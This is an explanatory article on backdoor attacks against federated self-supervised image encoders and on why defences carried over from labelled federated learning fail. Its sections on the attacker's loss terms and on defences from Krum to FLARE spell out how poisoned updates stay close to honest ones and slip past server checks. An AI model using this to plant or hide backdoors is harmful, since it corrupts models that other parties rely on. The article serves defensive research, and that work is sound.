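# Backdoor defences in federated self-supervised learning: whether they can be trusted and how to test them fairly

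## How an encoder is trained without labels across many clients, and how it can be backdoored

In federated self-supervised learning (FSSL), many parties jointly train one image encoder on their own unlabelled images, without sharing the images. An encoder is a neural network that turns an image into an embedding, a vector of numbers (512 for ResNet-18, a network common in this field's experiments). Images of similar things should get similar embeddings. Someone who wants to tell trucks from aeroplanes can then train a small classifier on the embeddings with few labelled examples, instead of training a large network from scratch.

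Self-supervised training needs a lot of data, and many of the images that could supply it sit on phones and street cameras, where privacy rules keep them. FSSL makes those images usable, but the coordinating server sees neither the images nor how a participant trained on them. A malicious participant can exploit this to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that makes classifiers later built on the encoder assign any image carrying a certain pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker chose. *BADFSS* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) and *EmInspector* (Qian, Wu et al., 2024) both present attacks of this kind, and each describes itself as the first study to do so.

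### One round of training

The federated part is older than the self-supervised part. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for mobile devices: the data stay on the device and only model updates travel. A round of FSSL has the same shape. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current global encoder. Each picked client *i* trains it further, for a few passes over its own unlabelled dataset *D<sub>i</sub>*, and sends back the resulting parameters *θ<sub>i</sub>*. The server then averages what it received:

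$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{i \in S^t} p_i\,\theta_i^{t}, \qquad p_i = \frac{|D_i|}{\sum_{j \in S^t} |D_j|}$$

Here *S<sup>t</sup>* is the set of clients picked in round *t*, and the weight *p<sub>i</sub>* is client *i*'s share of the images held by that set. This rule is called Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. The server sends out the new global encoder at the start of the next round, and the cycle repeats until the encoder is good enough.

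In Qian and colleagues' experiments, 25 clients hold 2,000 images each and the server picks ten per round, so each picked client has a weight of one tenth. If five of the 25 are malicious, the server picks two of them per round on average. Because the formula includes no check on what clients send, a fifth of the new encoder then comes from the attacker.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks may not give a working network. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of digit-recognition networks trained on separate samples of 600 images. The average was bad when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg meets that condition because every client in a round starts from the same global encoder. Averaging also dilutes whatever only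 a few clients have learned, which an attacker has to overcome.

Clients seldom hold similar images. One person may photograph dogs and another buildings. Researchers call such datasets non-IID, meaning that they come from different distributions. Experimenters usually imitate this by giving each client only a few classes of a standard dataset. *Divergence-aware Federated Self-Supervised Learning* (Zhuang, Wen and Zhang, 2022) did this with five clients and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its best off-the-shelf method reached 79.4% accuracy with two classes per client and 84.2% when every client had all ten. Non-IID data also make honest clients' updates differ, which makes dishonest clients harder to identify.

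### Learning from two views of one image

A client without labels usually trains its encoder with a contrastive objective. It makes two altered views of each image by random cropping, colour shifts and blurring. It then adjusts the encoder so that the two views get similar embeddings and, in most versions, so that views of different images get dissimilar ones.

The standard loss function for this is InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced under that name and which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still describes as widely used. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, use a form that comes to this, with *s* for the similarity of two embeddings:

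$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{e^{s_0/\tau} + e^{s_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_K/\tau}}$$

One view of an image serves as the query. Its embedding has similarity *s*<sub>0</sub> with that of the other view of the same image, and similarities *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s<sub>K</sub>* with *K* negatives, which are embeddings of other images. Each similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it lies between −1 and 1. The temperature *τ* sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from exact ones. As He and colleagues point out, the loss is the ordinary loss of a classifier that must pick the matching view from *K*+1 options.

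Suppose a query has similarity 0.8 to its matching view and 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 to three other images, with *τ* = 0.5. The exponentials are 4.95, 1.82, 1.22 and 0.67. The matching view has 57% of the total, so the loss is −log 0.57, or 0.56. If the similarity between the two views were only 0.2, the share would be 29% and the loss 1.25, close to the 1.39 of a random guess among four. Training adjusts the parameters to lower this loss. At *τ* = 0.07, the value He and colleagues use, the share in the first case is already 99.9%, so only negatives that look very much like the original still contribute to the loss.

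The loss rewards any feature that helps match the views, whether or not it is a sensible one. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) suspected that if cropping were the only alteration, a network could match views by colour alone, because patches of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution. Distorting the colours as well removes that shortcut, and they found the combination crucial. A backdoor trigger can also serve as a shortcut for matching views.

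Three methods recur in the FSSL literature. SimCLR (Chen et al.) uses the other images in the current batch as negatives, so it benefits from very large batches. MoCo (He et al.) uses a queue of embeddings from earlier batches as negatives, computed with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. BYOL, from *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub et al., 2020), uses no negatives. It trains a network to predict the embedding that a slow-moving average of itself gives to the other view of the image.

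In federated training, the choice among these methods has little effect on accuracy, but it does affect which networks the server receives. Zhuang and colleagues measured 78.1% for SimCLR, 79.1% for MoCo v2 and 79.4% for BYOL on CIFAR-10 with two classes per client. In their framework, a client uploads the encoder it trains directly and, with BYOL, a small prediction network. The slow-moving copy in MoCo and BYOL stays on the client.

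### From the encoder to a classifier

When the rounds are over, the user discards the layers that served only the contrastive loss and freezes the rest of the encoder, so its parameters no longer change. The user then runs a labelled dataset through the encoder and trains a downstream classifier, often a linear one, on the embeddings. Chen and colleagues reached 76.5% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, which matched a ResNet-50 trained with labels from the start. Some users fine-tune the encoder along with the classifier, but most tests of backdoors in FSSL keep the encoder frozen.

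A linear classifier computes a score *w<sub>c</sub>·z + b<sub>c</sub>* for each class *c* from the embedding *z* alone and picks the class with the highest score. Two images with the same embedding therefore get the same label, whatever they show. If their embeddings differ by a small vector *d*, the gap between the scores of two classes *c* and *c′* changes by at most ‖*w<sub>c</sub>* − *w<sub>c′</sub>*‖ · ‖*d*‖. An attacker who controls which embedding the encoder gives an image therefore controls its label, without needing to take part in training the classifier.

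### A backdoor without labels

In labelled training, a backdoor ties the trigger directly to a label. The classic attack, BadNets, pastes a small patch on training images and labels them as the target class, so the network learns to associate the patch with that class. FSSL has no labels to falsify, so the attacker instead changes the encoder to give any image containing the trigger an embedding close to those of the target class. Often the attacker aims for the embedding of a single reference image from that class. A classifier later trained on clean, correctly labelled data learns which region of the embedding space belongs to the target class, and it assigns triggered images to that class because their embeddings fall in the same region.

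In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2022), Saha, Tejankar and colleagues showed that classifiers can inherit a backdoor from an encoder trained in the ordinary, centralised way. They trained linear classifiers on poisoned encoders using only 1% of the labels of ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. When the trigger was pasted on the test images, these classifiers wrongly put an average of 1,058 images in the target class, compared with 31 for classifiers built on a clean encoder. The averages were taken over five target classes. The backdoor can also persist when the encoder is used for a new task. Qian and colleagues trained a backdoored encoder on CIFAR-10 and then built a traffic-sign classifier on it. The classifier put 98% of triggered images in the target class, compared with 5% when the encoder was clean.

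An attacker wants triggered images to end up reliably in the target class. The attacker also wants ordinary images to keep roughly the embeddings that an encoder trained without the attack would give them, so that nobody notices a loss of quality. *IPBA* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls these aims effectiveness and stealthiness. *ADCA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists persistence as a further aim, since a backdoor in FSSL has to survive many rounds of averaging with updates from honest clients.

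Two percentages measure these aims, both taken on the downstream classifier. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of untriggered test images that the classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. A successful attack has a high ASR and an ACC close to that of an unattacked encoder. The ASR should be compared with its value before any attack rather than with zero, because a ten-class classifier puts about a tenth of all images in any given class, whether or not they carry a trigger. Qian and colleagues measured a pre-attack ASR of 13.0% on CIFAR-10 and 0.75% with a hundred classes. The ASR also depends on other details of the measurement, such as which images are counted.

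### Poisoned images and poisoned training

Attackers differ in how much they control. In data poisoning, the attacker only alters training images, for instance by posting images that contain the trigger on public websites where clients may collect them. The clients themselves train honestly. In model poisoning, the attacker runs one or more clients and chooses their images, loss function and training length, as well as the update they send.

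Data poisoning works well in centralised training. Saha and colleagues pasted a trigger at random places on every image of one class and changed nothing else in the pipeline. They think the attack works because of cropping, since one view of a triggered dog picture may contain the trigger and the other only dog. The objective pulls the two views' embeddings together, so the encoder learns to treat the trigger as a feature of dogs. With Rottweilers as the target class, the number of triggered test images wrongly labelled as Rottweilers rose from 14 to 3,441 under MoCo and from 13 to 4,588 under BYOL. Two older methods that do not compare views, Jigsaw and RotNet, showed no such rise, which fits the explanation, but they also learn much worse encoders. Poisoning half of the class rather than all of it cut the average effect under MoCo to about a quarter.

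Qian and colleagues found that data poisoning was weak in the federated setting. They put a trigger on all truck images in CIFAR-10 (and on one class of CIFAR-100), trained for 100 rounds and got a low and unstable attack success rate (ASR). They give two reasons. The attack needs one view with the trigger and one without, and random cropping produces such a pair only some of the time. The link that does form between trigger and class is also weak and differs from client to client, so averaging removes it.

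The reasons are plausible, but the evidence is limited. The result appears only as a plotted curve, for one form of the attack. Averaging is also not the only difference from the work of Saha and colleagues, who used larger images and other training methods. This is not enough evidence to conclude that no data poisoning can succeed in FSSL.

Model poisoning produced different results. The table gives Qian and colleagues' figures with no defence in place and all malicious clients using the same trigger. The data were non-IID except for STL-10, a third image dataset, from which each client drew a random sample.

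| Malicious clients | ACC, CIFAR-10 | ASR, CIFAR-10 | ASR, STL-10 | ASR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 13.0% | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 70.4% | 56.5% | 54.2% | 16.0% |
| 20% | 70.4% | 96.9% | 99.5% | 75.3% |
| 30% | 70.2% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| 40% | 69.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% |

When 20% of clients are malicious, the attack on CIFAR-10 almost always succeeds and lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal it. Below that share, the outcome depends a good deal on the details. When each malicious client planted a different piece of the trigger, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was only 16.6% with 10% malicious clients, barely above the baseline, but 95.6% with 20%. The network also matters, since the ASR with VGG-19, an older design, was 44% with 20% malicious clients.

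These attackers colluded, put the trigger on every image they held, and by default started when the global encoder was nearly trained and continued for 30 rounds. The data poisoners could alter images from only one class and had no control over training. The comparison therefore shows how much an attacker gains from controlling training, but the two attacks were not matched for effort. Later attack papers have mostly assumed the stronger attacker. *HPE* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes one who can rewrite the loss function and alter local training at will.

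### Where a defence can act

Defences against these attacks are easiest to sort by the stage of the pipeline where they act, because the stage determines who can run them and what that party needs access to.

Most defences tried in FSSL act on client updates. The server compares the parameters that clients send in, then drops, down-weights, clips or adds noise to the suspicious ones before or during averaging. Krum, Trimmed Mean, FLTrust, FoolsGold and FLAME all work this way. They are transferred defences, meaning that they come from labelled federated learning. Qian and colleagues class Krum, Trimmed Mean and FLTrust as protection against sabotage that lowers overall accuracy, so backdoors were not their main target even in labelled federated learning.

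The server can also run a few images of its own through each encoder it receives and compare the embeddings instead of the parameters. FLARE, which comes from labelled training, and EmInspector, which Qian and colleagues designed for FSSL, both do this. Some papers do not separate this family from the previous one; *HPE*, by Wang and colleagues, puts FLARE among the defences that analyse model updates. However, the two families differ in what an attacker has to hide, since a small change in parameters can go with a large change in the embeddings of particular images. Both families need a server that can inspect each client's model separately.

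Other defences work on the finished encoder, so anyone who downloads it can apply them. Neural Cleanse and DECREE try to reconstruct a trigger from the network and treat success as a sign of a backdoor. Saha and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor rather than detect it. They trained a fresh encoder to imitate the suspect one on a small set of clean images, hoping that a trigger absent from those images would not carry over.

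PatchSearch looks for poisoned images in the training data so that they can be removed. In centralised training, whoever trains the encoder can run it. In FSSL, the server has no images to search, so the clients would have to run it, and a malicious client has no reason to do so.

The last chance to defend against a backdoor is when the working classifier receives an image. STRIP perturbs the image and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant, while Grad-CAM maps which region of the image drove the prediction. The classifier's operator can use either method without knowing how the encoder was trained, but by then the backdoored encoder is already deployed.

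## What defences from labelled training assume, and whether the assumptions hold without labels

To reject malicious updates, a server needs a rule for telling them from honest ones. Eight rules from labelled federated learning recur in the work on FSSL: Krum, trimmed mean, FLTrust, FoolsGold, FLAME, RFLBAT, DeepSight and FLARE. Each relies on an assumption about how the two kinds of update differ. Whether that assumption holds for a contrastive objective depends on what honest clients' updates look like under that objective and what malicious clients send.

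### What a malicious client sends

In the attack that Qian and colleagues studied, a malicious client starts from the clean global encoder, with parameters *θ*, and trains it into a backdoored one, with parameters *θ̃*. It minimises a weighted sum of two losses, with equal weights by default:

$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} s\big(f(x\oplus e;\tilde\theta),\,f(r;\tilde\theta)\big)\;-\;s\big(f(r;\tilde\theta),\,f(r;\theta)\big)$$

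$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} s\big(f(x;\tilde\theta),\,f(x;\theta)\big)$$

Here *f(x; θ)* is the embedding of image *x*, *x ⊕ e* is the image with the trigger pasted on, *r* is the reference image, and *s* is cosine similarity. *L*<sub>1</sub> moves the embeddings of triggered images towards that of the reference image and keeps the reference image's embedding close to the one the clean encoder produced. *L*<sub>2</sub> keeps the embeddings of the client's clean images close to their original values.

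When local training begins, *θ̃* equals *θ* and *L*<sub>2</sub> is at its minimum of −1. Any change to a clean embedding then raises *L*<sub>2</sub>, so minimising it limits how far those embeddings move. Honest clients train without this term, and their contrastive loss keeps moving the embeddings of their own images, with fresh random crops and different negatives at every step. On clean images, a backdoored encoder can therefore stay closer to the global encoder than an honest one does. Qian and colleagues argue that *L*<sub>2</sub> also keeps the parameters close to the global ones, which would defeat any rule that flags unusual parameters.

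Attackers can also keep backdoored models close to honest ones when training uses labels. *FLAME* (2021) describes backdoored models that differ from honest ones in neither direction nor size, because the attacker constrained the training or scaled the result down. FSSL may change how easily an attacker can do this. A labelled classifier outputs ten or a hundred class scores, while an encoder outputs hundreds of numbers per image, so *L*<sub>2</sub> constrains many more values.

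### Krum and trimmed mean: malicious updates lie far from the rest

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious participant can force any weighted average to any value, if it knows what the others send. Their alternative, Krum, does not average at all. The server picks the one update that lies closest to its neighbours. With *n* updates *V*<sub>1</sub>, …, *V<sub>n</sub>*, of which at most *f* are malicious, each gets the score

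$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert^2$$

where *N(i)* holds the *n − f − 2* updates closest to *V<sub>i</sub>*. The update with the lowest score becomes the global update. The rule needs 2*f* + 2 < *n*, so five clients can include one attacker.

This example uses five invented updates with two parameters each. Four come from honest clients. Each update's score is the sum of the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours.

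| Update | Position | Score when the malicious update is (10, 10) | Score when the malicious update is (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (0, 0) | 32 | 24 |
| Honest B | (4, 0) | 26 | 18 |
| Honest C | (0, 4) | 26 | 18 |
| Honest D | (3, 3) | **20** | 12 |
| Malicious | varies | 234 | **10** |

When the malicious update is at (10, 10), its two nearest neighbours are D, at a squared distance of 98, and either B or C, at 136. Its score is the sum, 234, and Krum picks the honest update D. When the malicious update is at (2, 2), its squared distance is 2 to D and 8 to each of the others. Its score is 10, the lowest of the five, so Krum picks it.

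In that second case Krum is worse than no defence, because the attacker supplies the whole new model instead of the fifth it would supply under plain averaging. This may be why the backdoor was at least as effective under Krum as under plain averaging in Qian and colleagues' experiments.

Blanchard and colleagues state when Krum is safe. Honest updates must be independent draws from one distribution with mean *g*, and their typical distance from *g* must be smaller than ‖*g*‖/*η*, where

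$$\eta=\sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

For five updates and one attacker, *η* is 4.2. The honest updates in the table have a mean of length 2.5, so the theorem's guarantee holds only if they lie within about 0.6 of that mean. They lie about 2.5 away, so there is no guarantee. For a round with ten clients of which two are malicious, the average case in Qian and colleagues' experiments, *η* is exactly 6, and the distance of honest updates from their mean can be at most a sixth of the mean's length.

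This condition is hard to meet in FSSL. If each client holds only two classes, the updates do not come from one distribution. Random cropping and changing negatives add scatter even between clients with similar images. The condition also gets harder to meet near the end of training, because the average update shrinks while the scatter may not. Qian and colleagues' attackers start at that stage by default. Most of this applies to labelled training as well, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a sharp difference between the two settings.

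Trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines it as sorting the values that the clients sent for one parameter, dropping the fraction *β* at each end, and averaging the rest. If we drop one value at each end from the five updates above, an attacker at (10, 10) loses its influence because 10 is the largest value for both parameters. The result is (2.33, 2.33), compared with (3.4, 3.4) for the plain average. An attacker at (2, 2) survives the trimming in both parameters, and its weight rises from a fifth to a third because only three values are left to average.

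The guarantee for trimmed mean again assumes that all clients draw their data from one distribution. With *m* clients holding *n* examples each and a malicious share *α*, the error in the learned parameters is of the order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones with a single minimum). Yin and colleagues also show that no method can do better in that case. The first term is the influence that the attacker keeps. It limits how far the parameters can drift, which is the right quantity to limit against sabotage. A backdoor needs only enough drift to move the embeddings of triggered images, and the bound gives no indication of how much that is.

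### FLTrust: malicious updates point away from a trusted one

In *FLTrust* (2020), the server trains a model of its own on a small clean dataset, for example 100 examples that its staff labelled by hand. This gives it a trusted update *g*<sub>0</sub>. Each client's update *g<sub>i</sub>* receives a trust score equal to its cosine similarity *c<sub>i</sub>* with *g*<sub>0</sub>, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales every update to the length of its own and takes the weighted average:

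$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_j \max(0,c_j)}\sum_i \max(0,c_i)\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

FLTrust needs *g*<sub>0</sub> to point in roughly the same direction as honest clients' updates, but it does not need most clients to be honest. In its original evaluation, it worked as long as the server's data did not differ too much from the clients'.

Without labels, the trusted images are easier to collect, but the trusted update is less reliable. A hundred labelled digits give a classifier's update a fairly definite direction, whereas a contrastive update from a hundred unlabelled images depends on the random crops and on which other images serve as negatives. SimCLR in particular works best with far larger batches. Updates from clients with two classes each will also align less with the update from a server that holds all ten. If honest clients' cosines are low and noisy, the trust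 scores no longer separate honest updates from malicious ones. Dividing by the sum of the scores makes this worse, because a malicious update with a cosine of 0.05 gets the same weight as an honest one with 0.05, however little either resembles *g*<sub>0</sub>.

FLTrust's rescaling step is another weakness. It lengthens short updates, on the reasoning that they usually come from honest clients. But an attacker whose *L*<sub>2</sub> term keeps the encoder near the global one may well send a short update too. If that update is a fifth as long as the server's, FLTrust multiplies it by five. Both weaknesses follow from the formula, but showing that they matter in FSSL would require measuring the cosines and lengths during training. Qian and colleagues report only how well the finished encoder resisted the attack.

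### FoolsGold: malicious updates resemble each other

FoolsGold, from *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), turns the idea behind Krum around. Its targets are sybils, meaning many accounts under the control of one attacker. Sybils pursue one objective, so their updates should resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do, provided that honest clients hold different data. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds, finds the highest cosine similarity between that sum and any other client's, and computes

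$$\alpha_i = 1-\max_{j\neq i}\, cs_{ij}$$

It then divides all *α<sub>i</sub>* by the largest, so that the most distinctive client has the value 1. Each client's weight is a steep function of the result, ln(*α*/(1 − *α*)) + 0.5, clipped between 0 and 1. A further step, called pardoning, protects honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil.

Leaving pardoning aside, FoolsGold gives a client no weight if its rescaled value is below 0.38 and full weight if it is above 0.62. Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.9 and the most distinctive honest client's highest similarity is 0.2. The sybils' rescaled value is then (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.125, so they get no weight. If the sybils' similarity were only 0.5 and the honest client's 0.4, their value would be (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.83 and they would keep full weight. FoolsGold therefore depends on sybils being much more similar to one another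 than honest clients are. It also cannot catch a lone attacker, and its designers recommend combining it with other defences.

FoolsGold penalises similar updates, so in theory it should suit FSSL, where non-IID data and random augmentation push honest updates apart and colluding clients aim at the same reference image. Yet it failed in tests by Qian and colleagues. They argue that existing defences fail because they all discard models that differ from the majority, but that does not explain why FoolsGold failed.

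A more likely reason is the choice of layer. In deep networks, FoolsGold compares only the updates to the output layer, because the size of a parameter there translates directly into class probabilities. An encoder has no such layer, so in FSSL FoolsGold must compare some other layer or the whole encoder. A ResNet-18 encoder has roughly 11 million parameters, and across all of them the part that malicious updates share may be too small to raise their similarity much. Comparing FoolsGold's similarity scores layer by layer would test this.

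### FLAME and RFLBAT: malicious updates separate into groups

FLAME combines three steps. The server first computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates and runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and labels everything else an outlier. The smallest group it may form is just over half of the clients, so malicious clients in a minority cannot form a group of their own. The server then clips the surviving updates to the median length *S* of all updates. Finally it averages them and adds random noise to every parameter, with standard deviation

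$$\sigma=\lambda S,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

where *ε* and *δ* come from differential privacy, a theory of how much noise hides the influence of individual data points.

In *FLAME*, filtering catches backdoored models that point in an unusual direction, and clipping shrinks those that the attacker scaled up. The noise has to deal with backdoored models that look honest, since *FLAME* concedes that nobody can guarantee to detect them all. The type of attacker that Qian and colleagues describe would rely on going undetected. Clipping would leave a short malicious update unchanged but shorten longer honest ones, which raises the attacker's relative influence. If honest updates point in widely different directions, the filter may also discard some of them and keep malicious ones near the middle.

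Noise can do little on its own, as the formula shows. With *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0.00001, common values in work on privacy, *λ* is 4.8. Each of ResNet-18's 11 million parameters would receive noise 4.8 times the length of a typical update. The combined noise vector would be about 16,000 times as long as the update and would destroy the encoder. A usable *λ* has to be smaller by orders of magnitude, which makes *ε* very large and the privacy guarantee very weak. FLAME relies on filtering and clipping to keep the required noise low. It proves its result for linear models and supports it for deep networks with experiments, all in labelled training.

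RFLBAT also sorts updates into groups. According to *Venomancer* (2024), the server first compresses the updates with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions along which they vary most. It then groups them with K-means, uses cosine similarity to pick the honest group, and averages only that group. *RFLBAT* (2022) reports good results with varying numbers of attackers, non-IID data and triggers split among several clients.

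This works if malicious and honest updates differ by about as much as the largest differences among the updates. Suppose that honest updates vary by ten units along one direction, because some clients hold animal data and others vehicle data, and that malicious updates deviate by one unit along another. A PCA that keeps one direction will keep the difference between animals and vehicles and drop the backdoor. Keeping more components can retain the backdoor, but K-means will still group clients by their largest differences. FLAME reports a separate problem with K-means. When one set of malicious clients planted a backdoor and another sent random models as a decoy, K-means with two groups put the backdoored models together with the honest ones.

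### DeepSight and FLARE: malicious models behave differently

DeepSight analyses how each client's classifier changed. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) describes its main steps. The server compares last-layer updates by cosine distance. It also feeds random inputs to every model and averages the class outputs to see whether the model favours certain classes. It groups the clients several times by different signals, combines the groupings into one distance between clients, and uses that distance to group them again. The *Venomancer* experiments used 20,000 random inputs for each of three random seeds.

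All of this assumes a classification layer, whose parameters and outputs reflect the labels that a client trained on. If a client relabels triggered images as trucks, training changes the parameters that compute the truck score. Clients in FSSL train no such layer. The same calculations could be applied to the encoder's final layer or to the small network that contrastive training adds on top, but the outputs there do not represent classes, so an excess in one of them does not identify a target. Of the eight defences, DeepSight has the clearest reason to fail without labels. Qian and colleagues describe it but did not include it in their comparison, so their experiments do not show how well an adapted version would work.

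FLARE (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) compares models' embeddings, so it needs no classification layer and carries over to FSSL without any change to its mechanics. It measures the distance between two models' embeddings of the server's images using the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between two samples, and treats models far from the rest as malicious.

FLARE's assumption that backdoored encoders produce the outlying embeddings may not hold without labels. *L*<sub>2</sub> keeps a backdoored encoder's embeddings of clean images close to those of the global encoder, while every honest encoder drifts in its own direction. The backdoored embeddings then lie in the middle, and the outliers that FLARE finds come from honest clients. Qian and colleagues plotted the embeddings of one image under 40 honest and 10 backdoored encoders. The backdoored embeddings were bunched together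 near the global encoder's, with the honest ones spread around them.

### The same kinds of defence with labels

These arguments would be stronger if the defences worked well with labels and failed without them. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) provides part of that comparison. The researchers trained image classifiers on 20 clients, all of which took part in every round, and attacked the classifiers in several ways. The table gives the ASR for BadNet (the BadNets attack) with a plus-shaped trigger. Six of the 20 clients were malicious (*v* = 0.30 in the paper), and the data were mildly non-IID. RFA replaces the average with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.

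| Defence | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.38% | 99.96% | 81.94% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.82% | 99.77% | 66.48% |
| FoolsGold | 2.90% | 3.70% | 3.75% |
| RFA | 36.41% | 73.73% | 73.73% |

When clients train with labels, Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one, nearly eliminates the backdoor on FMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. It makes no difference on CIFAR-10, even with labels. Comparing the FMNIST result with a failure on CIFAR-10 in FSSL would therefore overstate the effect of labels, because at least part of the difference comes from the dataset and network.

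FoolsGold held the attack success rate (ASR) below 4% on all three datasets. But when half of the clients were malicious and each planted a different piece of the trigger, which makes their updates less alike, the ASR on CIFAR-10 reached 63.21%. RFA has the same ASR on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to two decimals, and the same accuracy on triggered images, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

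Even for FoolsGold, the comparison with FSSL is loose. Qian and colleagues' attackers train with a term that keeps them close to the global model, while BadNet clients only alter their data and otherwise train normally. The studies also differ in the share of malicious clients, the number of clients per round and the networks. FoolsGold's results with and without labels could therefore differ because the output layer is missing or because the attacker is stronger, and only an experiment that changes nothing but the labels could separate the two explanations.

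The words "model-contrastive" in the title can mislead here. Zhang and colleagues train an ordinary classifier with labels and add a contrastive term to its loss:

$$L = L_{\text{Cla}}(w;\,x,y) + \mu\,L_{\text{Con}}$$

The first part needs the label *y* of every image. The second compares three networks' representations of the same image, pulling the one from the client's current network towards the one from the global network and away from the one from the client's own previous network. In FSSL, the client learns only from the contrastive objective, which compares views of an image rather than networks. In the July 2026 test, attackers could still tie the trigger to a label, and FoolsGold could still examine an output layer.

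### Which explanations have measurements behind them

The best measurements concern non-IID data and come from labelled training. Zhang and colleagues tested, on its own, a check that excludes clients whose average cosine similarity to the others is unusual. On CIFAR-100 with 30% malicious clients, BadNet's ASR was 2.24% with mildly uneven data and 20.95% with more uneven data. Adding the contrastive term, which makes honest updates more alike, lowered the ASR on the more uneven data to 12.30%. These results are strong evidence that variation among honest clients hides malicious ones.

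Scatter from uneven data cannot fully explain why these defences fail in FSSL. Qian and colleagues distributed the STL-10 data evenly, and none of the seven transferred defences they tried stopped the backdoor on that dataset either. They did not repeat the comparison on CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data, which would have shown how much the unevenness contributes.

Random augmentation is a plausible source of the remaining scatter. Qian and colleagues found that honest embeddings spread out even when clients' data came from the same distribution, which they attributed to small local datasets and random augmentation. However, they did not vary the augmentation, and labelled training uses random crops too. Removing labels could also make honest clients agree more. In labelled training, a client with only cats and dogs pushes the output layer towards those two classes, and training without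 labels removes that layer and the disagreement it causes. Training the same clients with and without labels and recording the angles between their updates would show which effect is larger, and would take little compute.

The claim that malicious encoders stay close to the others is well supported for embeddings but weakly supported for parameters. The plot of 50 encoders covers only one image, and it uses t-SNE, which distorts distances when it flattens 512 dimensions into two. A count over 100 images gives stronger evidence. On average, a test for excessive similarity to the other encoders' embeddings flagged a malicious encoder's embedding for more than 70 of those images. For parameters, Qian and colleagues infer the small deviation from the failure of Krum and similar defences, so using that deviation to explain the failure would be circular. The lengths of the updates and the distances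 between them would show whether the deviation is small, and any server that runs Krum already computes those distances.

Models trained without labels have no classification layer, so DeepSight cannot be used in its original form and FoolsGold has to be changed. Measurements are still needed to show how much effectiveness each defence loses and whether another layer could be used instead. The concern about FLTrust's trusted update is plausible but untested.

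The attacker's stealth confounds all of these explanations. Transferred defences also fail in labelled training when the attack is stealthy enough, and attacks in FSSL experiments usually are stealthy. Missing labels may therefore explain less of the failure than they seem to.

### Newer labelled defences

Recent work on labelled training supports that suspicion. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) built an attack called COVERTLAYERS, which confines the backdoor to the layers that matter most for it and limits the size and direction of the change. Over 200 rounds, the attack reached an ASR of 99.67% against Multi-Krum, 32.84% against FLAME, and 1.53% against their own defence, FedMAST, which they published in September 2026.

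FedMAST combines many weak signals, on the assumption that an attacker who suppresses one will disturb another. The server computes 22 features of each update, such as its length, its angle to the average and the statistical shape of individual layers. It then looks for unusual values, unusual combinations within four chosen pairs of features, and departures from what it accepted in earlier rounds. Six more features measure how the spectrum of a client's later layers drifts from round to round.

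Much of FedMAST would need rebuilding for FSSL. Nine of its 22 features use the classification layer, for example its share of the total change, and so do three of the four pairs. The six drift features and the measures of length and angle do not, so a reduced version could run on an encoder. Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST only with labels, and no FSSL test appears to have been published as of early December 2026.

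Other new defences depend more heavily on labels. In *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026), clients exchange models directly, without a server. For each output label, a client searches for a small pattern that makes a received model assign images to that label. Uneven data cause false alarms, because an honest client that holds mostly cat images will shift its model towards "cat". Clients therefore compare the patterns they found. Patterns from a real trigger look similar across clients, while false ones look random. An encoder has no output labels to search through, so a version for FSSL would have to look for patterns that draw many images towards a single embedding, without knowing which embedding the attacker chose.

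## A 2024 comparison of eight defences by the designers of one of them

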